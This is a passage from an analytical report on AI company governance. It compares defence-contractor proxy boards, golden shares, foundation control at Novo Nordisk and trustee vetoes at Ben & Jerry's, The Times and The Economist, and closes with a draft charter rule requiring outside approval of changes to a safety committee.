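A proxy agreement goes further by transferring almost all the foreign owner's voting rights to at least three American proxy holders, who also become directors. They run the business largely without the owner, which keeps its financial interest and a say over a few major decisions, such as selling the company. The government approves the proxy holders, who must meet similar tests of citizenship and independence.

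Companies under either arrangement must also have a permanent board committee called the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and any executives on the board who hold clearances. The foreign owner's representatives cannot join it. The standard agreement also delays the removal of an outside director until the government has approved a successor, except in special cases.

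These rules fix most of the weaknesses in the safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic. They determine who can sit on the committee and who can chair it, and they stop the owner from dismissing an inconvenient director. They work partly because the government only has to judge whether a person is loyal, independent and able to protect secrets, which its investigators already do for other jobs. It does not have to judge the person's business sense.

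Companies accept the intrusion because they want the contracts. A contractor that ignores its agreement can lose its clearance, and much of its business as a result. AI developers with classified contracts also depend on clearances, but section 117.11 applies only where there is foreign ownership or influence.

### Golden shares

A golden share has little economic value but gives its holder, often a government, a veto over specified decisions. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. Its share in BAE Systems protects rules that require the company's chief executive and most of its directors to be British. The government does not have to approve each candidate, because anyone can check a director's nationality.

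The American government acquired a broader golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. Trump had to approve the purchase on national security grounds, and the share was a condition of his approval. The share lets the government appoint one independent director. The company also needs presidential consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants.

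The administration used this power within about three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. The company dropped the plan after the government objected and cited its rights under the golden share. The episode had more to do with jobs than with national security in the ordinary sense. A president with a veto over an AI company's board might likewise use it for whatever was politically urgent at the time.

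China has gone further with an AI developer. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also builds large AI models. The stake gave the buyer the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it appointed a government official. The other two directors can outvote him, but ByteDance has good reason to take his views seriously because the government he works for regulates it.

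European judges have tried to limit this kind of discretion. In three decisions in June 2002, the EU's Court of Justice rejected French and Portuguese powers to approve investments in privatised companies, because the governments had not set precise criteria for refusing. But it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions and had to act within a short time and give reasons, and a court could overturn the objection. These cases concerned the free movement of capital, but the Belgian conditions are a useful model for limiting a political veto.

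### What would carry over to AI

A regulator's workload would be small. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta have about 40 directors among them. If one in eight left each year, there would be about five replacements to assess, compared with the thousands that the ECB handles. The regulator would have time to interview every candidate and speak to their former colleagues.

Finding people to do the interviews would be harder. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has staff who can test models, but it has no authority over boards and no experience of vetting directors. New York's financial regulator has that experience but lacks staff who can test models. Few people have the expertise both would need, and they move between companies and government. Paul Christiano, for example, has a role at both OpenAI and the US centre. If more people held such positions, an AI regulator could become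 as close to the companies as the FSA was to HBOS.

Some of the criteria would transfer easily to AI. A regulator does not need a theory of AI safety to check whether a candidate has lied to investors, owns shares in a supplier or has time for the job. These checks would have been useful in the dispute over which OpenAI directors count as independent.

Competence is much harder to define. Bank regulators know from long experience that a director should understand capital, credit and liquidity. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Suppose one candidate has built large models and thinks catastrophic risks are exaggerated, while another has run safety at a nuclear power station but cannot interpret a model's test results. A regulator could reasonably prefer either, so a refusal for lack of competence would often be based on a disagreement about AI policy.

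A government might also refuse a candidate for political reasons. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the military use of its models. If the department had held a veto over Anthropic's directors, it could have pressed for people who would drop those limits. A separate agency with that veto would not necessarily be independent of the president, who might be able to dismiss its members, as Trump did with the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

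Even a fair regulator would need some way to enforce a refusal. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and a defence contractor needs a clearance to do classified work, so both could lose a lot by defying the government. An AI developer does not need a federal licence to train or release a model in the United States. Unless a new law set a serious penalty, a company could seat the rejected director and pay the fine.

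## How have trusts and foundations used power over company boards elsewhere?

Trusts and foundations have had the most effect on company boards when they held enough votes to choose the directors. In late 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, replaced most of its board in just over three weeks. Bodies that could only approve or object have had less success. At The Times of London, independent directors had a legal veto over the hiring and firing of editors, but the owner still got rid of editors he no longer wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner changed the rules on who could sit on an independent board, and its chair lost her seat.

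### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a nonprofit that aims to give its companies a stable basis and to fund research and humanitarian work. According to Novo Nordisk, the foundation held about 28% of the company's share capital and 77% of the votes in November 2024, through an investment company called Novo Holdings. Its share of the votes is larger because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy.

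With these votes, the Foundation can elect directors at a shareholder meeting without anyone else's support. But it would usually need other shareholders to agree before it could change the articles of association, the company's rulebook. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, such a change generally takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting.

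The dispute began after Novo Nordisk, which had launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021, lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Its share price had been falling since mid-2024. The Foundation asked for more board seats and a quicker change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. In May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive would step down. Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, joined the board as an observer.

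By October the two boards could not agree on who should sit on the company's board. The company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills but otherwise keep continuity, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", as Novo Nordisk (2025) put it when it called a special shareholder meeting. The chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors said they would not stand for election. Kasim Kutay of Novo Holdings was the only shareholder-elected director who remained, along with the four directors elected by employees.

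The departing directors did not try to win the vote. They said that, given the Foundation's majority, a quick election would at least make clear who would govern the company. Lund told the meeting that the disagreement was about "governance principles" as well as names, according to a news report by Gronholt-Pedersen (2025). Sørensen complained that the old board had been too slow to deal with the company's decline in the United States. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, also described the dispute as being about speed.

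On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors. The Foundation had about 77% of the votes, enough to elect them without any other shareholder's support. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025) reports that CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the candidates.

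The new directors also rearranged the board's committees the same day. Sørensen became chair of the committee that helps choose future directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent then. Three more were elected in March, which made five of the eight independent (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The Norwegian fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection, according to *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026).

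The Foundation had a principle that the company's chair should be independent of it. The Foundation's board made a temporary exception for Sørensen, on the grounds that the company needed someone with deep experience of the business, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ*. He stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings so that he would not chair all three organisations. But no outsider had to agree to the exception, so the Foundation could set the principle aside whenever it chose.

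It is too early to judge whether the change helped the company. *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that eight members of its top management left or announced their departure between spring 2025 and November 2026. Some of them left before the new board arrived. The case shows how quickly a controlling foundation can act. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation would act cautiously, because this one wanted its company to move faster.

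### Who controls the Foundation?

The Foundation's board is largely self-perpetuating. Seven of its ten members hold their seats under the Foundation's own rules, and the sitting members among these seven elect new ones for one-year terms by a two-thirds majority. Employees of the group's companies elect the other three, who take no part in nominating the seven. The Foundation counts four of the seven as independent.

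A Danish public authority supervises foundations that own businesses, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and checks that they follow the law and their own articles. Under the Foundation's *Articles of Association*, its board must prevent any sale of the A shares. The board can give up control of the company only in connection with a transaction such as a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if two-thirds of its members and the Danish authority agree. OpenAI's foundation can give up its controlling shares without the state's consent.

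The Danish authority's consent protects the Foundation's control but not the company's directors, so the authority did not have to approve Lund's departure or Sørensen's arrival. Minority shareholders who disliked the new board had no one to appeal to unless they could show that someone had broken the law.

### What research finds about foundation-owned companies

Foundations control several other large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and Maersk, so researchers have been able to compare foundation-controlled companies with those that have ordinary owners. Economic theory gives reasons to expect foundation-controlled companies to do badly. The foundation's board members don't get rich if the company prospers, and outsiders can't take over a badly run company if the foundation refuses to sell.

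The evidence does not support this prediction. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations performed no worse than the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, reported that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer.

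According to an often-repeated figure from this Danish research, a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving to age forty, compared with about 10% for other companies. Selection could explain much of that gap, because founders often give a company to a foundation late in their own lives, when the company has already survived for decades. Suppose that of 1,000 new companies, 200 are still operating after twenty years and 100 after forty. A new company then has a 10% chance of reaching forty, but one that joins a foundation at twenty has a 50% chance, even if the foundation does nothing for it.

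Comparing companies of the same age would remove this error, but the companies given to foundations may still have been stronger to begin with. Founders are unlikely to set up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail, and a company with steady profits and little debt is easier to give away. To measure the effect of foundation ownership properly, researchers would need a case where companies went to foundations almost at random, and no country has provided one.

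Managers may turn over less at foundation-owned companies because foundations are patient and let a good chief executive work through a bad year, or because they are lax and keep a poor one. A safety-minded board would want a patient owner. Sudden changes can still happen when average turnover is low, as the departures at Novo Nordisk show.

A study by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, first circulated in 2013, may be the most useful one for designing AI companies. They measured "managerial distance", meaning how separate the foundation's board was from the company's management, at about a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that a more distant foundation judges a company more as an outside owner would. The finding counts against boards that share many members, like OpenAI's, and against Sørensen's two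 posts as chair. But large, successful companies can more easily afford two separate boards, so success may have produced the distance.

Thomsen (2016), in *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk*, also examined the company as a success story, and considered how far foundation ownership explained why it had outperformed Eli Lilly, Sanofi and the S&P 500 over the previous decades. One company's success is not enough evidence to answer that question. In 2025, the same foundation removed most of the board after the company had fallen behind Eli Lilly.

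All of these studies measure profits, survival or management, because those are in company accounts. They do not measure whether a foundation made its company give up profit to protect people outside it, which is what a safety trust is for.

### Ben & Jerry's and the changing rules on eligibility

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for about $326 million. Under the merger agreement, Unilever took charge of finances and operations and could choose the chief executive after consulting the Ben & Jerry's board. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Most of its members would be independent of Unilever. These independent directors, called Class I directors, were to nominate their own successors, although Unilever owned the shares.

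A dispute over the arrangement began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever bypassed the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that wanted to keep selling in the West Bank. The independent directors, who had a majority on the board, voted to sue, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the parties settled that December.

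Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of suppressing statements about the war in Gaza and planned criticism of Donald Trump. It later accused Unilever of removing a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had left voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Magnum then set new conditions for serving on Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, and two other long-serving independent directors became ineligible.

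Magnum argues that these were ordinary reforms. It told Reuters that they were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with governance elsewhere in the group (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). It also pointed to an audit that had found weak financial controls at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity where Mittal was a trustee. In September 2026 it called her conduct as chair "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

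Mittal says the companies tried to discredit her because she supported Palestinian rights, and she has sued them for defamation in San Francisco. They have asked the court to dismiss the case. Ben Cohen, one of the two founders, thinks the dispute is about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

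Magnum's nine-year limit is a problem because Magnum set it during a lawsuit and immediately applied it to people on the other side. The length itself is unremarkable, and many companies treat directors as less independent after about nine years. The owner would have less to gain from the timing if a term limit applied only to directors who joined after its adoption. The misconduct allegations are a separate matter. An owner with good evidence of misconduct would need some way to remove a director, and a neutral person could decide whether the evidence was good enough.

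On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Axadle's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Claiming Unilever Silenced Its Social Activism* reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of another, and held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the Class I directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors.

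The judge did let the directors contest the new eligibility rules, and also allowed claims over $4.5 million in allegedly missed payments to proceed. It is therefore still undecided whether an owner can remake an independent board by changing who is eligible to sit on it. But the directors have already been off the board for most of a year, and the ruling leaves them with a much narrower case than they had hoped for.

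The independent directors' main weakness was that the contract gave them responsibilities without clearly letting them enforce all of those responsibilities in court. A safety organisation would have the same problem if an AI developer promised to give it a veto but made that promise only to an investor.

### The Times and its independent national directors

Rupert Murdoch already owned two of Britain's best-selling newspapers when his company bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The government could have referred the purchase to the competition authority, but instead allowed it on conditions meant to protect the papers' independence. Breaking those conditions would be a criminal offence.

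The conditions gave a central role to six "independent national directors" on the board of the papers' holding company. The owner could not appoint or dismiss either paper's editor without the approval of a majority of the six. The owner also needed their consent to sell the papers, and they would settle disputes between an editor and the owner. When one of the six left, the others had to approve the successor, so Murdoch could not fill the group with friends without their agreement.

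The independent directors' power was first tested within about a year. Murdoch had moved Harold Evans, a celebrated editor of The Sunday Times, to The Times with their approval, and in March 1982 he asked Evans to resign. The directors could have refused to approve a dismissal, but Evans resigned after several days of resistance, so they never had to vote on one.

In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans wrote that Murdoch had undermined him by complaining about the paper's politics and never giving him a proper budget, and that outside guarantees could not protect an editor from an owner who wanted him gone. Murdoch's supporters answered that Evans had overspent and lost the support of his own staff. Both accounts could be partly true, and on either one, a veto over dismissal did little for an editor who still depended on the owner for money.

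Andrew Neil, who edited The Sunday Times from 1983 to 1994, later told a House of Lords committee that editors knew what Rupert Murdoch thought on every major issue and understood that they had a leasehold on the job, not a freehold. Murdoch told the committee that the independent directors were there to prevent him from interfering at The Times and The Sunday Times, and contrasted the two papers with his tabloids, where he did intervene.

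The veto had a more visible effect in 2013, when the independent directors withheld approval of John Witherow as editor of The Times because they feared that the owner was preparing to merge the two papers. The company had chosen Witherow to replace James Harding, who resigned in December 2012 after learning that the owner wanted someone else. Witherow ran The Times as "acting editor" for about eight months until the directors confirmed him.

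The directors delayed a formal appointment and drew attention to a possible merger, but the owner's candidate did the job throughout. A consent right over directors would be just as easy to avoid if a rejected candidate could attend board meetings as an adviser or acting director. The right would work better if the outgoing director stayed on until the approver accepted a successor, as the Pentagon normally requires for outside directors at defence contractors.

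The independent directors also depended on the government to keep the conditions in force. In 2019 ministers relaxed them at the company's request so that the two papers could share journalists, and in February 2022, again at the company's request, the government removed them altogether. There was a reasonable case for this, because the market for news had changed greatly since 1981. But the owner had negotiated the purchase of the papers and the removal of the conditions with different ministers, and the editors and directors whom the conditions protected could not prevent their removal.

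### The Economist's trustees

The Economist has an older safeguard that no minister required. When new owners bought the magazine in 1928, they gave a group of trustees special shares. These shares pay no dividend and carry no ordinary vote, but the trustees' consent is needed to appoint the magazine's editor or the company's chair, and to transfer the shares that elect the directors. The trustees appear to choose their own successors.

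The trust shares work much like a privately held golden share. Their power over the chair makes them the closest parallel here to outside approval of a change to a company's board, but that power does not extend to the other directors. One class of shareholders can appoint seven of the thirteen directors, and another class can appoint six.

In 2015 the publisher Pearson sold its half of the company, the largest change of ownership in recent times. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, raised its holding to about 43%. The trustees had to approve the deal, and they did. The company also changed its articles so that no shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes.

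No refusal by the trustees has become public. They may be ineffective, or the company may propose only people it expects them to accept, as many European banks do with their regulator. The trustees may also have had little to object to. Because of the 20% limit, they do not face an owner like Murdoch, who could dismiss everyone else involved, so their record is little evidence of how they would fare against such an owner.

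### Money, information and removal

| Holder of the power | What it can do | Source of money | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Elect and replace the shareholders' directors | Its own investments | Sitting members, apart from employee representatives |
| Independent directors of Ben & Jerry's | Oversee the social mission and nominate successors | The company | Themselves, under eligibility rules set by the owner |
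| Independent national directors of The Times, until 2022 | Approve or refuse editors | The company | The owner proposed, existing members approved |
| Trustees of The Economist | Approve or refuse the editor and the chair | No income from their shares | Apparently themselves |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the only one of the four with plenty of its own money. The company paid dividends of 11.70 kroner a share for 2025. If Novo Holdings still owned 28.05% of the 4.465 billion shares, it received about 14.7 billion kroner, or more than $2 billion. The Foundation could pay for lawyers, a search for directors and a long dispute. But the dividends also give it a reason to care about sales, which raises the same worry about bias as the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

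The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had the opposite problem, because it depended on contributions from the ice-cream company. It joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying them, though Magnum said it remained committed to funding the charity. A company has bargaining power over a trust that has to ask it for money each year, even if nobody makes a threat. Anthropic's trustees receive pay but no shares, which avoids the bias in favour of sales but makes a secure budget more important.

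Access to information mattered most at Novo Nordisk. Sørensen attended the company's board as an observer for several months before the Foundation decided to replace its directors. Kutay was already a full member, and employees had elected representatives to the boards of both the company and the Foundation. The Foundation therefore knew a good deal about how the directors were performing. Trustees who meet only when someone sends them a candidate's name must rely on what the company tells them about the candidate, and they may not learn that a chair or an editor is under pressure to leave.

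The power to appoint directors proved far more decisive than the power to object. The Foundation could get its way without a court or a minister, and nobody could stop it by waiting for it to give up. It also used that power to replace five independent directors who, as far as outsiders can tell, had sincerely disagreed with it about what was good for the company.

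## Should outside parties have to approve these changes, and how would a rule be written?

An outside party should probably have to approve any new seats that a board creates for itself and any changes to a safety committee. A veto over every new director is harder to defend, because it would weaken shareholders' power to replace bad directors and could leave seats empty for months.

Few writers address this exact question. Most scholars of AI companies ask more broadly whether people whom investors cannot dismiss should control the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company faces when creating such a board, including who should sit on it and whether its decisions should bind the company. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) goes well beyond outside approval and proposes putting AI under purpose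 trusts, the kind of trust Anthropic uses, so that projects with different priorities could coexist.

Anthropic's Trust has had a narrow consent right of this kind. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, examines the company's charter before its listing. According to the paper, Anthropic could not change the number of directors without the Trust's consent, unless it was adding seats and the Trust elected at least half of them. With four of seven seats, the Trust would have had at least five of nine if two were added, and six of eleven if four were added. An increase therefore needed consent only if it could threaten the Trust's majority. If the clause survived the listing, the founders cannot outnumber the Trust's directors by adding two seats and filling both.

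### Would approval make safety promises credible?

When a developer promises that a committee can stop a dangerous release, outsiders have to rely on directors who may be gone next year. Requiring an outside party's consent to the directors' replacements makes the promise more credible, because the company cannot choose them alone.

Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, explains why a detailed contract cannot do the same job. A company can promise not to sell certain assets or give its executives stock options, but no contract can specify how to judge the next director's character or when to dismiss a chief executive. The board has to keep some discretion, so the company's purpose depends on who the board's members are. Tallarita wants AI companies to give outsiders "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce that purpose, even after the original decision makers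 have left or changed their minds.

Requiring outside approval would let the approver block changes, but it wouldn't give the approver an incentive to use that power well. Fried and Reiter think nobody can supply a good incentive, because an aim such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. Tallarita also warns that outsiders can hardly judge a director's character, and an approver would have the same difficulty.

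The board's legal duty to manage the company is a serious objection to a broad approval right, because directors would remain responsible for the business while someone else decided who could join them. Tallarita adds that too many limits on a board's discretion would be impractical and possibly invalid, and that no serious competitor could work in a "contractual straitjacket". Delaware law lets a charter restrict the board, as the trial judge in the Moelis case accepted, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how far the restriction goes. Directors remain free to run the business if the approver rules only on the membership of a three-person committee, but not if every director and senior executive needs approval.

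*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives a different reason for doubt. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure makes companies give up their social aims. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent it by limiting shareholders' power. The chapter argues that the bigger threat is "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and provide something it cannot do without. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares about a year apart. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied the computing power it needed to operate.

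A formal veto would not remove this pressure. If staff threaten to resign unless a director leaves, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the approver could refuse consent at first and still have to give in later.

The chapter discusses two remedies that would change the superstakeholders' financial incentives. One is to pay staff partly in shares, with the number depending on whether the company met its safety goals over three years. A board that had drifted could manipulate those goals, so the chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust. But some dangers might take a decade to appear, which is too late to affect pay.

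The other remedy is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If a company has 1,000 shares and the loan converts into another 250, every existing owner's percentage falls by a fifth, including the employees'. A developer could make any unapproved change to its safety committee the trigger, so that the people best placed to force the change would see their own stakes shrink. The chapter concedes that few investors would want to lend on such terms. At a company worth a trillion dollars, the loan would probably have to be enormous.

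### Packed boards and bad directors

The case for approval is strongest when a board is about to change its own membership to win a vote. In the earlier example, an approver could have blocked the appointments of F and G before they took their seats and overturned the safety committee's decision. This would do the company little harm, because it rarely needs two more directors urgently in the middle of a dispute about a release.

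Requiring approval for removals has a greater drawback, since it can protect directors who deserve to go. Suppose director E has stopped reading the safety tests and votes with whoever spoke last. To remove E from the committee, E's colleagues would have to convince an approver who has never been in a meeting with E. If shareholders also needed approval to vote E off the board, E could keep the seat by staying on good terms with the approver. A rule can avoid most of this entrenchment by covering only the committee and not shareholder elections.

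Fried and Reiter make a broader case against what they call "guardians", people who can override investors and answer only to themselves. Critics usually say guardians do too little because they give way to investors and staff, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in the West Bank, but the Israeli licensee ended up with everything it needed to sell there permanently, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. At OpenAI, Altman's dismissal was apparently at least partly about safety, but after he returned, many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start possible competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases guardians harmed or endangered investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

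These are only two cases, and both have other explanations. Unilever's share price also suffered from its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers. More importantly, the guardians in both cases could act on their own initiative. Ben & Jerry's directors announced a boycott, and OpenAI's dismissed a chief executive. The holder of a consent right can do neither, so it is less likely to cause a crisis but also less useful against a board that is already reckless.

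A veto can still do harm by causing delay. Suppose criminals are using a released model to hack hospitals, and the company has a safer version ready, but the committee has lost two members and can't approve it until they are replaced. If the approver takes a month to accept replacements, the company must either leave the dangerous version in use or withdraw it from everyone. The rule therefore needs to treat changes that reduce risk differently from new releases.

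An approver can also exploit a vacancy. If the committee cannot approve releases until someone fills its empty seats, each week of delay costs the company money, and the approver could demand something unrelated in return for its consent. A deadline and a neutral person who can settle the dispute both help.

Existing vetoes make deadlock more likely. Before Anthropic's listing, certain board decisions could require either the vote of a particular investor-chosen director or at least 61% of the directors in office, according to Fried and Reiter. The Trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have made those decisions without another director's vote. Each veto may be reasonable by itself, but several together can leave nobody able to act.

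### People without a vote

Outside approval could also protect people who are harmed by a dangerous model but have no vote in the company. Shareholders with a conscience are not an adequate substitute, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses Hart and Zingales's theory to explain why. Suppose a bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by causing harm offers to buy it at a higher price, and a woman with 100 shares would make an extra $1,000 by selling. She might turn the money down if her choice alone decided the outcome. But as one of a million shareholders, she knows that her refusal would change almost nothing, so she and nearly everyone else sell, and the company can end up doing something that most of its owners would have rejected.

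However, somebody has to decide who represents the public, and the company has a strong incentive to influence that choice. *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* proposes choosing the members of AI ethics boards through "qualified informed lotteries". A lottery makes it difficult for the company to pick members who favor it. But whoever draws up the list of qualified people has a lot of influence over who can be chosen, and the company can still win over members after the draw, for instance with the prospect of a job.

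A government with the power to approve these changes could misuse it for political ends, as the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use suggests. Conditions like those on Belgium's golden shares would reduce this risk, but a company that depends on government contracts might not dare to sue the government.

Despite these dangers, there is still a case for government involvement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Tallarita similarly thinks good corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long term, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). A cautious board could not "pull the plug" on a system that was already uncontrollable. Strine (2025), a former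 chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the "enduring importance of external regulation".

Competition strengthens their argument. Fried and Reiter expect little public benefit from guardians at one or two companies, because rivals without guardians will take up any profitable projects those companies abandon. An approval rule would also bring little public benefit if only the most careful developers adopted it.

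A law could require every large developer to have an approval rule but leave decisions about individual directors to a body outside the government. No government official could then reject a director, and no large developer would gain an advantage by refusing to adopt the rule. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) ask what the government can do to help nonprofit forms balance innovation with safety. The same question applies to approval rules, which the government could encourage, for instance, by favouring developers that have one when it awards contracts.

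### Shareholders, regulators and trusts compared

Shareholders have the great advantage that nobody has to appoint them. They also have the clearest incentive, but it is the wrong one for this purpose, because they gain from a profitable release and bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Getting their approval is also slow, because a listed Delaware company must give at least ten days' notice of a meeting and usually needs much longer to collect votes.

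A regulator can demand documents and punish a company for lying, and courts and legislators can hold the regulator to account. But it may not have time to use its powers. Tallarita notes that state attorneys general are too busy and short-staffed to police nonprofits closely.

A trust or council can move fastest and recruit people for their knowledge. Tallarita's idea of "cognitive distance", the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the technology's risks, is useful in choosing them. He thinks AI companies need more of it on their boards. Board Agenda reports that he suspected that OpenAI's old board had too little because it contained many AI experts, and that the new one might have too little because its members were mainstream business people. An approver made up entirely of either group would have the same weakness.

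Trusts do worst on accountability. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that the shareholders who can enforce Anthropic's Trust might sue trustees who hurt the company, but not trustees who let it take profitable risks.

The record of older trusts is only somewhat reassuring. The Hershey Trust controls about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has similar power over Novo Nordisk in Denmark. Fried and Reiter point out that both depend on their companies' profits to fund their charitable work, so they seldom have to choose between the mission and the money. An approver at an AI company would have to make that choice in the cases that mattered. Fan and Nguyen link the friction on OpenAI's board, and the later loss of alignment staff, to OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit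 and a for-profit company.

| | Shareholders | Regulator | Trust or council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Share price | Public safety, but also politics | A written purpose, with little to enforce it |
| Knowledge | Mostly limited to what the company publishes | Can demand documents, but has few AI specialists | Depends on who joins and what the company must disclose |
| Speed | Usually weeks | One to three months in banking | Days or weeks |
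| Accountability | Bear some of the losses; need not give reasons | Courts and legislators | Weak unless the founding document adds it |

A mixed council seems the best of these choices. Shareholders can choose some of its members, a law can require it to exist, and courts can review its refusals.

### A specimen rule

The draft below and the results of the tests that follow are the author's own. A lawyer would need to expand the draft considerably. It is for a Delaware company with a three-member safety committee, which can allow a release only if at least two permanent members agree. The approver is the Council from the earlier example. "Unconnected shareholders" are those with no ties to management or to anyone who controls the company.

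1. The company needs the Council's approval to change the number of directors or their votes, or to fill a board seat between shareholder elections. It also needs approval to add or remove a committee member, to change members' terms or eligibility, or to reduce the committee's powers or access to information. The same applies to any merger, change of legal home or transfer of models that would have a similar effect. Shareholders remain free to elect and remove directors.
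2. The Council has five members and makes decisions by three votes. Unconnected shareholders elect two members. Two more come by lottery from a list of qualified people that an independent scientific body maintains, and these four choose the fifth. Members serve one six-year term, own no shares in AI developers and may not work for the company for three years afterwards. The company always keeps five years of the Council's budget in a separate fund.
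3. The Council has 21 days to decide, starting when it has received the company's reasons and all the relevant facts. If it does not answer, an appointment to an existing empty seat takes effect, but any other change fails.
4. If a committee seat becomes empty, the board can immediately appoint a stand-in for up to 60 days from a list of directors whom the Council has already approved. A stand-in can vote to stop a release but not to allow one. The company never needs a committee vote to withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards.
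5. The board can suspend a committee member for up to 30 days for alleged serious misconduct. A retired judge, whom the company and the Council have chosen together in advance, decides whether the member must leave. A vote on a release is never misconduct. During the suspension, the company cannot release any model that the member has voted against. The judge can also remove a Council member for misconduct.
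6. The Council can refuse a candidate for dishonesty, a conflict of interest, or a lack of time or relevant knowledge. It can refuse any change that appears designed to reverse a safety decision. It publishes its reasons within seven days, leaving out private details. After it has refused two candidates for the same seat, the company and the Council each name one person, and the judge chooses between them within 14 days.
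7. A change without the necessary approval has no effect. The Council, any director, or unconnected shareholders with 1% of the shares can ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the rule. The company can ask the court to overturn a refusal that has no permitted reason.
8. The rule is part of the charter, and the Council holds one share with a separate vote on any amendment to it. An amendment also needs a majority of the unconnected shareholders' votes. Two-thirds of those votes can end the rule without the Council's agreement, but only after twelve months. New conditions for serving on the Council apply only to future members.

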